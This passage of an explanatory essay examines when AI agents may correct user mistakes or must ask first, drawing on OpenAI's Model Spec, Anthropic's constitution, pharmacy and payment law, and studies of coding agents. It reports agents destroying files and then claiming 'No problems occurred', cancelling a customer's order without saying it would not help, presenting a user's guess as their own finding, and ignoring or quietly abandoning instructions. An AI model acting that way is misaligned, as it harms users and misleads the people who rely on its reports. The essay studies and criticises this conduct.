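### Where the estimates go wrong

The calculation is reliable only if the probabilities used in it are accurate. When Kernighan and colleagues compared their program's scores with how often it was right, the two agreed fairly well. But they did this in groups of 20 words, which is too few to distinguish a program that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 99.8% of the time, the threshold for sending a file to the client. An agent that was right exactly 99.8% of the time would have about a 5% chance of making 1,500 corrections in a row without an error, so even a perfect record of that length would only just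 show that an agent met the threshold.

At these stakes, even slight overconfidence can lead an agent to correct an error silently when it should ask. If *L* is 500 and the agent puts its confidence at 0.999, it calculates an expected cost of 0.5 for a silent correction and goes ahead. But if its corrections at that level of confidence are right only 99% of the time, the expected cost is actually 5, five times the cost of asking. For high stakes, a developer would do better to require a query than to rely on the third decimal place of the agent's confidence.

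The loss can be even harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI coding agents that damaged or leaked people's files or were vulnerable to doing so. It classed 207 of the reports as confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among these reports, where it was clear whether the user could recover, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, including 23% in which everything affected was lost. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

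A small error can cause a large loss. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but did not mark the character as an ordinary one. On a command line, "~" normally stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. Kukich mentions that a typographical error in a software patch contributed to telephone outages in the United States in the summer of 1991.

In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 42% of the harm fell outside the folder the agent was working in, where it had less reason to look. Of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% describe it carrying on as if nothing had happened. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Such an agent cannot warn the user in time, so *d* depends entirely on what the user notices.

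These reports can't show how often agents do damage, because people rarely post about files that an agent handled correctly. Zhong and colleagues also left out cases in which the user explicitly asked for the destructive action, so a customer table ruined by the surname rule would not be among them. But the reports show that *L* should be an average that includes the worst cases. If the loss from a wrong deletion is 5 in 99 cases out of 100 and 10,000 in the remaining one, the average is about 105. An agent that considered only the typical case would correct without asking at a probability of 0.8, when the threshold should be about 0.99.

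One remedy is to reduce the loss, so that the agent has less to estimate. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent inspect and undo the effects of its commands. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still held for the user's review. A system like this would protect the customer table, but it can't unsend an email.

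The rule also assumes that the user answers a query correctly. Users in Durham and colleagues' trial habitually pressed the return key to accept whatever their email program suggested, so the researchers warn against making "yes" the default reply to a proposed correction. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which agents ask for approval so often that people start to approve everything. If the consultant approved half of all wrong corrections without reading them, the average cost of the query about the client's file would rise from 1 to about 2.4, hardly lower than the cost of sending the file without asking.

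Finally, the cost of asking depends on when the question arrives. LookOut treated silence as a no and withdrew after a wait, whereas DWIM treated it as consent. Neither default suits every task. Suppose the consultant is asleep, the client needs the forecast by 7 a.m., and missing that deadline would cost 30. The threshold for sending the file falls from 0.998 to 1 − 30/500 = 0.94, so the agent should attach Q3_forecast.xlsx and explain the change in a message for the consultant to read in the morning. Delaying the invoice a few hours costs almost nothing, so the agent should leave it unsent and ask the consultant in the morning.

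## Written rules on who may correct what

An agent can compare expected outcomes to judge which response would probably serve the user best, but not to determine whether it is allowed to give that response. Suppose an agent reads the consultant's mail and becomes 99% sure that "clean" means removing entries that share an email address. Deleting those rows might have a better expected outcome than waiting for an answer. But the consultant never told anyone to delete rows by email address, so if the deletion went wrong, the agent alone would have decided on it.

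The calculation already covers this in part, because it can count a user's dislike of unauthorised changes as a harm, and many rules about permission probably began as summaries of such harms. But the agent would have to estimate how much the user dislikes these changes, and an overconfident agent is likely to get that wrong too. A written rule doesn't depend on the agent's estimate, and the user can read it before delegating anything. It also leaves users free to make choices that the agent would have predicted wrongly.

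An agent can more easily infer permission to correct a slip than another kind of error, because the correction carries out the user's own decision. But the agent also decides what counts as a slip. Regulators and legislatures have addressed this problem in pharmacies and banks by specifying which parts of an order someone else may change, or which part prevails when two conflict. AI developers have begun to publish their own rules, which leave more to judgment.

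### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's public Model Spec (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the version of 27 October 2025, a model should lean towards asking for confirmation or clarification before it takes "any potentially costly actions" if the user seems to have made a mistake. For example, the user may have forgotten a "not", or given contradictory details that suggest they mistyped or misremembered something. The same rule applies when an instruction doesn't fit the user's apparent intent, and when pasted text may contain instructions from someone else.

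An instruction that seems to be missing a "not" shows why the rule favours asking. If a user writes "Send the client the draft before I have approved it", they may well have left out "do not". The agent should first hold the email whether it plans to correct the instruction or ask about it, and asking then takes little extra effort.

For less risky work, OpenAI prefers that models make a safe guess and state their assumptions. It also wants them to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users have ordinary, reasonable preferences. A model that summarises Q3_forecast.xlsx and names the file it used would comply. But OpenAI says models should minimise side effects such as sending emails and deleting files, and the consultant's instructions all involve doing one of these.

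Another passage seems to give the model more freedom. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions and developers' above users'. Before following an instruction, the model has to decide whether it is "applicable". An instruction "suspected to be mistaken" is not, and models should typically ignore instructions that are not applicable. The passage refers to the section on user errors, so the sensible reading is that the model should ask if the action could have serious consequences, not that it may drop any odd instruction on mere suspicion, including many that the user intended. Even on that broader reading, an agent that set aside the surname rule would not be authorised to delete rows by some other rule, because it would have no valid instruction to delete anything.

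Two further sections limit what an agent may do on its own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date them to September 2025, when the company was adapting the Model Spec to models that take actions. The first requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or alter, and when it must stop for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. Before booking, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit and asks the user to confirm. The agent must then keep to the agreed limits even if crossing them seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the task within them, it has to ask for wider ones.

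The user can also set the limits through a product setting. If a programmer turns on a coding tool's option to apply changes automatically, the model may edit the code without asking each time. OpenAI warns against limits so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything, as the users of Durham and colleagues' email program did.

Under the second section, agents should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. When an action is not, they should limit the damage by making backups or trying it out first. In one example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. In the approved reply, the model offers to list the newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, then asks whether the user agrees. Archiving is safer, but the user asked for deletion, so the model needs their consent to archive instead.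 The example does not settle the harder case of a user who gives an exact list of emails to delete. The question would then add little protection and come close to the needless confirmations that OpenAI warns against.

### The October 2026 version

OpenAI replaced this version several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now take more consequential actions and therefore need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. The new text also explicitly limits how freely models may correct requests. According to thezvi's commentary, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases the user did not anticipate, and that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgment in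 place of the user's. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

This limit applies more to mistaken plans than to slips. An agent that replaces the surname rule is predicting what the user would decide after hearing the problem explained. Under the new text, it should explain the problem and let the user decide.

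The new examples also distinguish between inferring a preference and acting on it. In one that thezvi quotes, a user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby, and the model has seen an old order confirmation in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI approves of asking whether to add a note about the allergy. It rejects placing the order without raising the allergy, and also rejects adding the note without asking. The user very probably wants the note, but it would give a restaurant private medical information. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may apply priorities that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. Disclosure is enough in this case because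 nothing leaves the conversation.

OpenAI also lowered the authority of the section on side effects from "root", which neither users nor developers can override, to "user", which both can override with an explicit instruction. thezvi regrets the change but mentions an argument that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change does make clear that a user may tell an agent to delete files without asking first.

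General permission to act without asking may not cover a case with something wrong in it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under $5,000 without asking. The model must still stop if there is a question about the bank details, because the user agreed to routine payments and presumably did not have a problem with the account in mind. Likewise, a consultant who lets an agent send invoices without approval has not agreed to let it send one whose figures contradict each other.

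These rules describe what OpenAI wants, but its models do not always follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Model Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Training may also fail to produce the intended behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A user who needs an agent to stop before every deletion would therefore be safer giving it an account that cannot delete anything than relying on the Model Spec alone.

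### Anthropic's constitution and older design guidelines

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on ranked rules and more on judgment. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so a substantial rewrite would be too liberal. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask for clarification.

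The constitution also gives users the right to make decisions within their purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way. If Claude notices other bugs along the way, it should point them out without necessarily fixing them. Claude therefore has much more freedom to comment than to make changes. Under these rules, an agent could tell the consultant that the surname rule would delete entries for different people, but it could not replace the rule with a better one unasked.

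The constitution gives less help with the invoice. The consultant is entitled to choose the price, but the request doesn't make clear which price they chose. "Neither too literally nor too liberally" rules out extremes, such as sending contradictory figures without comment or rewriting the whole invoice, but it doesn't settle whether the agent may change the total to €4,900 and tell the consultant. Since three corrections are possible, the instruction to ask about genuine ambiguity probably means the agent should ask before changing the total.

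Design guidelines for earlier assistants deal mainly with when to ask. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt* recommends that a system unsure of the user's goal ask a question or do less. For example, an assistant placing a phone call might ask whether the user means Bill G. or Bill C. Google's *Confirmations* separates confirming the details of a request from confirming an action, and distinguishes between explicit, implicit and no confirmation. Both guidelines are useful when a system may have misunderstood the user, but they are little help when it has understood the request and the request itself contains an error.

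### Prescriptions

Pharmacists have much more exact rules, especially for controlled drugs such as morphine, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. In Britain, the Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001 set strict requirements for the form of these prescriptions. For instance, the prescriber must write the total quantity in both words and figures. If the rules allowed no errors, a misspelled word could leave a patient in severe pain waiting for a new prescription.

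Regulation 16 therefore lets a pharmacist correct minor typographical errors and spelling mistakes, and complete a quantity that the prescriber gave only in words or only in figures. The pharmacist must meet four conditions:

1. After exercising all due diligence, they are satisfied on reasonable grounds that the prescription is genuine.
2. After the same diligence, they are satisfied that they are supplying the drug as the prescriber intended.
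3. They make the amendment in ink or another indelible form.
4. They mark the prescription so that others can attribute the amendment to them.

The second condition resembles Lord Nicholls's requirement that a court know the substance of what Parliament meant. The pharmacist must also have looked for evidence, so a confident first impression is not enough. The last two conditions rule out silent correction, so anyone who later reads the prescription can see the change and ask the pharmacist about it.

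The permission is narrow. Under guidance from the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, errors in the dose, form or strength go back to a prescriber, as does a missing date. In Reason's example, a physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A pharmacist who knows the drug may be almost certain that a decimal point is missing. But although the error is only one character long, correcting it changes the dose tenfold, so it isn't minor and someone with authority to prescribe has to make the change.

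Schedule II drugs, such as oxycodone, are the most tightly controlled drugs that doctors in the United States can prescribe. Under the traditional policy of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a pharmacist may add the patient's address to a Schedule II prescription after verifying it. They may add or change the dosage form, strength, quantity or directions only after consulting the prescriber and getting their agreement, and should note the consultation on the prescription. They may never change the patient's name, the prescriber's signature or the drug itself, except to substitute a generic version where state law allows it.

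In 2007 the DEA contradicted this policy in the introduction to a rule on another subject, writing that a pharmacist could not change the drug's name, strength, form or quantity on a Schedule II prescription even after an oral consultation. It later acknowledged the conflict and has since referred pharmacists to state rules and their own professional judgment. The three groups are therefore a guide to common practice, and a pharmacist has to check whether their state is stricter.

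A pharmacist may never change the items that identify the patient, the drug or the person who authorised the supply. Changing any of them in effect produces a different prescription, so the prescriber has to write a new one. For an agent, the closest equivalents are the recipient of a payment and the records to be deleted. The agent can treat these items just as strictly with much less inconvenience, because the user can issue a new instruction in a one-line reply.

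Strict rules block some corrections that everyone would agree were right, which is the disadvantage Doerfler saw in the strict standard for statutes. A patient may wait overnight for a drug because nobody is at the clinic to confirm the strength. Regulators can defend that strictness for drugs that kill people in overdose and have an illegal market, but it would be hard to justify for a misspelled filename in a request to summarise a spreadsheet.

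### Cheques and bank transfers

Payment law often resolves contradictory terms by a fixed rule rather than by what the customer meant. One example is section 3-114 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that American states have enacted with some variations. Under this section, words prevail over numbers, so a cheque with "four thousand two hundred dollars" in words and "$4,900" in figures is for $4,200. Typewritten terms prevail over printed ones, and handwritten terms prevail over both.

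The bank doesn't need to estimate which amount is more likely or call the customer. The rule has some basis in probability, since it is easier to mistype a digit than to write out the wrong number in words, but it applies even when other evidence favours the figures. It gives up some accuracy so that everyone who handles the cheque reaches the same answer. The rule settles only the amount of the cheque, so if the customer owed $4,900, they still owe the remaining $700.

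Section 4A-207 applies a similar rule to bank transfers. If a payment order names one person but gives another person's account number, the bank that receives the money may rely on the number as long as it does not know about the conflict, and it has no duty to check that the two match. This allows banks to process payments by machine. In recent years, banks in several countries have added checks that warn the payer of a mismatch before the money leaves, but the American rule does not depend on them.

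The rule doesn't protect a bank that knows the name and number belong to different people. If it pays anyway, the payment is valid only if the recipient was entitled to the money. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a forged email led a company to send more than $550,000 to an account at a credit union. The transfers named the company's real supplier, but the account belonged to someone else. The credit union's software had flagged the mismatch, but no employee reviewed the warnings. The Fourth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, ruled for the credit union, holding that only actual knowledge of a mismatch counts.

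Such a rule gives a bank little reason to read its own warnings. Copying it for agents would be a mistake, because an agent could then escape responsibility for the invoice by not multiplying 14 by 350. An agent has to read the whole request anyway, and the multiplication takes almost no effort. Once it notices that the figures disagree, it is in the same position as a bank that knows about a discrepancy.

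Section 4A-207 also protects customers who did not know how the bank would resolve a conflict between name and number. If the number leads to someone who was not entitled to the money, a customer that is not itself a bank need not bear the loss unless its own bank can prove the customer had notice that the receiving bank might pay by number alone, even if the name belonged to someone else. The same condition is fair for agents. A developer could decide that the date prevails over the weekday, or the total over the daily rate, but users need to know which prevails so that they can get it right.

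OpenAI's own precedence rule is that a later message from the user replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. This suits a user who changes their mind, but it doesn't settle the consultant's invoice, because all three figures are in the same message. The 2026 version also allows for standing instructions. Clubic and thezvi both describe a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model checks first, then orders the cake if the user confirms the exception. According to Clubic, it should not ask about cupcakes for a child's class, since the user was worried only about impulsive orders.

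### The rules compared

The table shows how each set of rules divides up the decisions.

| Rules | May be fixed alone | Needs consent | Never changed | Must be recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Unclear points in low-risk work, by a safe guess | Costly actions after a suspected mistake, and anything outside the agreed limits | The agreed limits, unless the user changes them | Assumptions and side effects |
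| Anthropic's constitution | Wording whose sense is clear from context | A different method from the one the user wants | Decisions within the user's own purview | What Claude did and did not do |
| British controlled-drug rules | Minor typographical and spelling errors, and a quantity missing its words or figures | Dose, form, strength and date, which a prescriber must correct | Anything contrary to the prescriber's intention | The amendment, in indelible form, and who made it |
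| Traditional DEA policy | The patient's address, once verified | Dosage form, strength, quantity and directions | Patient's name, prescriber's signature and the drug, apart from generic substitution | The consultation with the prescriber |
| Cheques (UCC 3-114) | Nothing, because the words prevail | Any other amount, by a new cheque | The amount in words | Nothing under this section |
| Transfers (UCC 4A-207) | Nothing, because a bank unaware of the conflict may use the number | In practice, payment once the bank knows of the conflict | The account number, if the bank relies on it | Proof of notice, if the loss is to fall on the customer |

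The pharmacy rules are the best model for an agent, because they sort corrections by what the changed item does. The British rules also require a record of every correction a pharmacist makes without asking. The payment rules suit large volumes of standard documents, where nobody has time to ask and the same two items keep conflicting. Requests to agents vary too much for a long list of precedence rules, though a few could help with common conflicts, such as a weekday that doesn't match the date. The developers' rules cover the widest range of tasks but leave the agent to decide what is costly or ambiguous, so two agents could apply them in good faith and treat the same invoice differently.

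### The consultant's request under these rules

The misspelled filename resembles the errors a British pharmacist may correct. If the agent has searched for the misspelled name and found only one plausible match, it can be satisfied that it is sending what the user intended. It should report the change, as the pharmacist marks the prescription. OpenAI's 2025 text supports more caution, because sending a client the wrong file could do serious harm. The agent should go ahead only if the correction is permitted and the potential harm from a mistake is acceptable.

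The agent has no general permission to follow the number in a date over the weekday when the two conflict. It can choose Tuesday 15 December if the client's messages show that this is the intended day, and otherwise it has to ask. The user could avoid being asked by setting a rule in advance for which one to follow. The rule would sometimes produce the wrong day, but the user would have chosen to accept that risk.

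The figures on the invoice should be treated like the strength and quantity on an American prescription. They determine what the client owes, so the agent needs the consultant's agreement before changing any of them. A precedence rule would be less suitable here than for the date, because the client would be billed the wrong amount if the rule picked the wrong figure.

With the surname rule, the agent may count the affected rows, copy the table and explain the problem. It needs consent to delete a different set of rows, however good the alternative. It also needs consent to move the rows to a separate table because, like archiving the emails, this would replace the action the user requested.

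A user who delegates similar work every week could give most of these permissions once:

> Correct a misspelled filename if only one file fits, and tell me. If a weekday and a date disagree, use the date, and tell me. Ask me before changing an amount or a recipient, or deleting anything I have not described exactly.

Under this instruction, the agent would propose Tuesday 15 December without waiting for an answer, but it would still have to ask about the invoice. The last clause would not protect the customer table, because "every row whose surname occurs twice" describes the rows exactly. To prevent this, the consultant would have had to foresee a deletion rule that is precise but wrong.

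## When the user specifies a method that will not work

The consultant meant the rule to delete rows by surname, even though it will not clean the customer table. An agent that deleted rows by email address instead, without saying so, would be overriding the consultant's decision rather than correcting a slip. The agent also cannot tell from the wording which other method the consultant would choose.

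A silent change would also mislead the consultant into believing that no surname in the table occurs twice, and the consultant might later look customers up by surname alone.

Programmers call a common version of this the XY problem, in which someone asks for help with X, their attempted solution, when they need Y. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder stereo when the real trouble is a terrifying rattle from the engine. The paper argues that an agent that faithfully carries out X has still failed to communicate, because it has missed the user's goal. That is right if the driver has not thought about the engine, but the driver may know that the car is going to the scrapyard next month and just want music until then. An agent can allow for both possibilities by mentioning the engine and leaving the decision to the driver.

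### Wrong diagnoses in program repair

Most of the evidence comes from coding, where tests show whether a method worked. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on repairing 538 faulty Python programs under three conditions: with a correct diagnosis of the bug in the request, with a confident but wrong diagnosis, and with no diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis placed the bug in a part of the program that was not the cause and told the model what to change there.

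| Model | Solved with correct diagnosis | Solved with wrong diagnosis | Solved only with correct diagnosis | Solved only with wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 518 | 459 | 68 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 485 | 323 | 175 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 397 | 313 | 118 | 34 |
| GLM-5 | 466 | 302 | 187 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 484 | 353 | 147 | 16 |

The last two columns leave out the programs that a model solved under both diagnoses or failed under both. The paper's chi-square values, which measure how unlikely such a lopsided split would be by chance, do not match the formula it gives for them. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the formula yields 45.2, not the printed 38.5. The counts are lopsided enough that this does not change whether the effect is real.

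One of the programs traces a path around a grid. It crashes when the walker has to turn back, because it calls a function named to_back, which the programmer had defined as to_backt. This is an ordinary slip of the kind DWIM was built to correct. The wrong diagnosis given to the model places the error in to_right, the function that turns the walker to its right. According to this diagnosis, a walker facing left should move two steps down the grid and keep facing left, although the existing code correctly moves it up. Qwen3-Coder changed that part of to_right, making the walker both move and face down, and left the misspelled name alone. The program then passed 5 of its 99 tests.

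With the correct diagnosis, Qwen3-Coder fixed the name, but the program still passed only 30 tests, the same number as with no diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis made the result worse, but the repaired program still had at least one other error besides the misspelled name. This example is not among the 118 in the table, because the model failed it under both diagnoses.

### Did the models obey?

Jaiswal and colleagues call the pattern "blind obedience". Showing obedience requires comparing results under wrong diagnoses with results under no diagnosis, rather than under correct ones. A model that used correct diagnoses and ignored wrong ones would still solve more programs when given a correct diagnosis, so its row in the table could look much like the others.

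The researchers ran the condition without a diagnosis but report its results only in charts. They state in the text, without exceptions, that a wrong diagnosis led to worse results than no diagnosis, but the chart's caption limits that claim to Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

GPT-5.3 Codex solved 459 of the 538 programs, or 85%, when given a wrong diagnosis. A model that only followed the diagnosis should have left the bug in place. So in most cases GPT-5.3 Codex must have fixed something it had not been told to fix, unless the diagnosis was better than intended. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that models follow wrong instructions "without resistance".

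The models also had little opportunity to object. In the only repair prompt printed in the paper, which is for the condition without a diagnosis, the model is told to return the corrected code without explanations or commentary. In all three conditions, a program extracted the code from the answer and ran the tests, so a model that replied "the fault is not in to_right, shall I look elsewhere?" would have failed.

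The models also had little room to reason. GPT-5.3 Codex ran with low reasoning effort, which may partly explain why it did best, and the other four ran with none. Each answer was limited to 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and an answer that reached the limit without a finished program failed every test. The paper reports that more reasoning did not help, but it tested this only without a diagnosis, and the models often reached the token limit before writing any code. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model with room to reason would reject bad advice.

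### Repeated repair

Jaiswal and colleagues then tested whether the damage grows. They took the programs that a wrong diagnosis had left with more failing tests than before and put them through up to five more rounds. In each round, GPT-5.1 Codex wrote a new wrong diagnosis from the code alone, and the model under test received it together with a failing test. Models that followed bad advice in the first round were no more likely to resist it in the fifth. The researchers then stopped the bad advice and let each model work alone for another five rounds. Most of the programs still did not recover, and the paper calls this damage irrecoverable.

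These labels go beyond what the experiment measured. The paper counts a model as obedient if the program still fails any test after the last round, or if the model reaches the output limit, regardless of whether the model followed the advice. In one case, GPT-5.1 Codex told Qwen3-Coder to remove a special case that Qwen3-Coder itself had added earlier. The advice was good, and following it raised the number of passing tests from 25 to 90 out of 103. The paper records this case as sustained obedience, even though Qwen3-Coder left the code unchanged when it received new, incorrect diagnoses in the next two rounds.

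"Irrecoverable" means only that the model, working from the damaged code, did not repair it within five rounds. A developer could restore the saved original in seconds. The researchers compare this recovery rate with that of models working alone on the original programs, and say that only the starting point differs. But the damaged set contains only programs that the model had failed in every earlier round, so they were probably harder to begin with. Code can also deteriorate without bad advice. When Qwen3-Coder worked alone on the grid program, the code went from passing 30 tests to passing none.

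The experiments suggest that if more tests fail after an agent tries the user's method, the agent should go back to the last good version before trying anything else.

### Bad advice compared with no advice

XYEval makes the comparison that is missing from the counts. Wu and colleagues added a misleading suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks, usually a sentence or two beginning "I think", and left the task and its correct solution unchanged. They tested five recent models with medium to maximum reasoning, and on most of the benchmarks the models could use tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real bugs in open-source software) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks).

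| Model | Bugs, no suggestion | Bugs, misleading suggestion | Command line, no suggestion | Command line, misleading suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 | 68.8 | 67.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 | 70.8 | 68.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 | 71.4 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 61.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 76.5 | 58.0 |

Scores fell in 29 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark across all six benchmarks, so bad advice leaves current agents worse off than no advice, even when they can reason and run tests. On real bugs, scores fell by 7 to 17 percentage points, much less than the term "blind obedience" suggests. Ordinary users' wrong guesses would probably lower scores less, because for most of the benchmarks a model that had seen the correct answer wrote the suggestions to mislead.

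In a further test, the researchers ordered two of the models to follow the user's suggestions exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro still fixed 50.2% of the bugs and Gemini 3.5 Flash 60.6%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the agents' use of tests to correct themselves. That is a good result for a user who wanted a working program. But if the user had reasons for the method, perhaps because another team owns the file with the real fault, the agent may have disobeyed a direct order. The benchmark counts the fix as a success in either case, because it checks only whether the final program works.

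### Recognising a bad method and resisting it

Jaiswal and colleagues claim that models follow a wrong diagnosis even when they can identify it as wrong. After the repairs, the researchers showed each model the faulty program again with the wrong diagnosis, and asked whether the diagnosis identified the real cause. The models had to answer CORRECT or INCORRECT, and overwhelmingly chose INCORRECT.

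All the diagnoses in this test were wrong, so a model that always answered INCORRECT would have scored perfectly. The test therefore cannot measure how well models distinguish correct diagnoses from wrong ones. As with the direct questions in ConInstruct, the models may also have recognised the error only because they were asked about it, and not while repairing the program.

The records of what agents wrote as they worked are better evidence on this. Wu and colleagues had a language model search these records for points where an agent went along with a misleading suggestion, and sort those points by type. In most cases the agent accepted the suggestion as fact (53.5% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.3% for GPT 5.5). Less often, the agent expressed doubt and complied anyway (from 2.1% of cases for GPT 5.5 to 19.0% for Claude Opus 4.8). Agents might have doubts that they do not write down,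 but on this evidence most agents that follow bad advice have not examined it.

The results were different in simulated customer service conversations about flights, shop orders and phone problems, where a customer claimed that an unhelpful step, such as upgrading to business class, would solve everything. The agents noted the flaw in their private reasoning in 92% of conversations on average, but the three Gemini models failed to tell the customer in 23% to 34% of the conversations where they had noted it. In one conversation, a customer who had wanted to change some T-shirts to purple said that cancelling the order would solve the problem. The agent cancelled the whole order, worth $2,772.44, without mentioning that this would not get the customer purple T-shirts.

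Developers have to treat two failures separately. An agent that never examines the user's method needs to check it before acting, for instance by reproducing the bug. An agent that finds the flaw but stays silent needs to be willing to tell the user, and more checking will not help. This second failure is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

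Agents can also adopt the user's idea and present it as their own. After a user wrongly suggested that the fault was in a function called stack, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself". On the software bugs, such first-person claims more than doubled when the user made a misleading suggestion. A user who read such a report would think the agent had independently confirmed their guess.

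More reasoning probably helps against misleading advice. *CodeCrash* tested 17 models on predicting the output of programs that came with false hints in ordinary language. Performance fell by 23.2% on average, but by only 13.8% when the models wrote out their reasoning. Models trained to reason at length were more robust, although a plausible false hint could make them write two to three times as much.

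A general warning about the XY problem in the agent's instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the command-line tasks from 36.0% to 55.1%, but its score on software bugs stayed at about 69%. The study included no sound suggestions, so it cannot show how often a warned agent would reject them. Fu and colleagues found that such warnings can do harm when the user's guidance is correct.

### Agents that substitute their own method

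Agents can also cause problems by disregarding instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined the files in which software projects tell coding agents how to work. It found average compliance of 59.8% among 2,053 instructions that could be checked against the agents' changes. Agents tended to follow an instruction either always or never. The compliance figure does not show why agents departed from instructions, some of which may have been bad.

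*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that think of a solution that meets the user's requirement, then settle for one that does not because it seems good enough. In the paper's example, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying new data only to the fields that had failed, as the user required, but settled on another approach before writing any code. Since an agent can abandon a sound requirement this way, its belief that it has found a better method is not enough to justify changing the method without telling the user. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in coding agents, groups ignored instructions with unrequested changes because both depart from the task the user set.

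### Choosing what to do

An agent that doubts the user's method can object and wait for a reply, follow the method but warn the user, carry out the sound part and hold off on the rest, or propose an alternative. It can also combine these responses. The right combination depends on what the method would do if the agent's doubt is justified.

The agent should object and wait for the user's reply when the step would destroy something or reach other people, or when later work would build on the result. It should give the fact behind its objection and not just its opinion. For example, it should say "This rule deletes both Anna Weber and Jonas Weber" rather than "this approach may not be ideal", so that the user can judge the problem.

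If the user can easily undo the change, it is often better for the agent to make it and warn that it won't work. Suppose a user wants a report to load faster and tells the agent to store a result in memory, but the agent has measured the delay and found that it comes from somewhere else. The change is harmless and takes a minute, so the agent can make it, report that loading still takes nine seconds, and name the real cause. This also respects the user's right to choose the fix, which Anthropic's constitution protects. The agent has to give the warning when it delivers the work, or the user could spend a week thinking the change had helped.

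Many requests state both an aim and a method, which often lets the agent do part of the work. In the grid program, the user wants the program to work and thinks the fault is in to_right. An agent that runs the program once will see an error message naming to_back. It can correct the misspelled name, which serves the aim and is easy to reverse, and leave to_right alone. It should then explain that a walker facing left already turns correctly, and ask whether the user still wants to_right changed. If the user had asked for the change to to_right without saying they wanted the program to work, the agent should point out the misspelled name and ask before correcting it.

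An alternative is most useful when the agent has tested it. The agent can run its own method on a copy and report what happened, so the user can choose between the two methods based on results rather than opinions. If the agent doesn't know the user's aim, it should ask first, because its proposal may otherwise solve a problem the user doesn't have.

The agent should not drop an objection just because the user repeats the request. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer ask Codex and Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor clean code (reorganise it without changing what it does). Nearly all the measurable improvement came in the first round. The agents left the code unchanged in 454 of 3,000 turns. They openly declined in 83% of these turns and asked for a concrete goal in 61%. But all five models resumed editing at some point after they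 had stopped.

The simulated developer was not allowed to say what to change or why, so it could not answer when the agents asked about a goal. A real user who repeats a request after reading the objection has usually made a decision, and the agent should respect it if the consequences are the user's to accept. A user who has only written "refactor further" again may not have read the objection, so the agent can repeat it in one sentence before doing anything slow or hard to undo.

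### When to carry out an unsound method

Sometimes the user wants the method because it is unsound. An old accounting program may depend on a total that someone calculated wrongly 20 years ago, and a new program that calculates the total correctly will not work with it. A scientist who wants to know how much a flawed method distorts the results has to run it.

A user may have a good reason to ask for advice that will not work. For their experiments on wrong diagnoses, Jaiswal and colleagues needed GPT-5.1 Codex to write advice that pointed to the wrong part of the program. Advice that pointed to the real fault would have spoiled the experiment, and the good advice about the special case did spoil it slightly.

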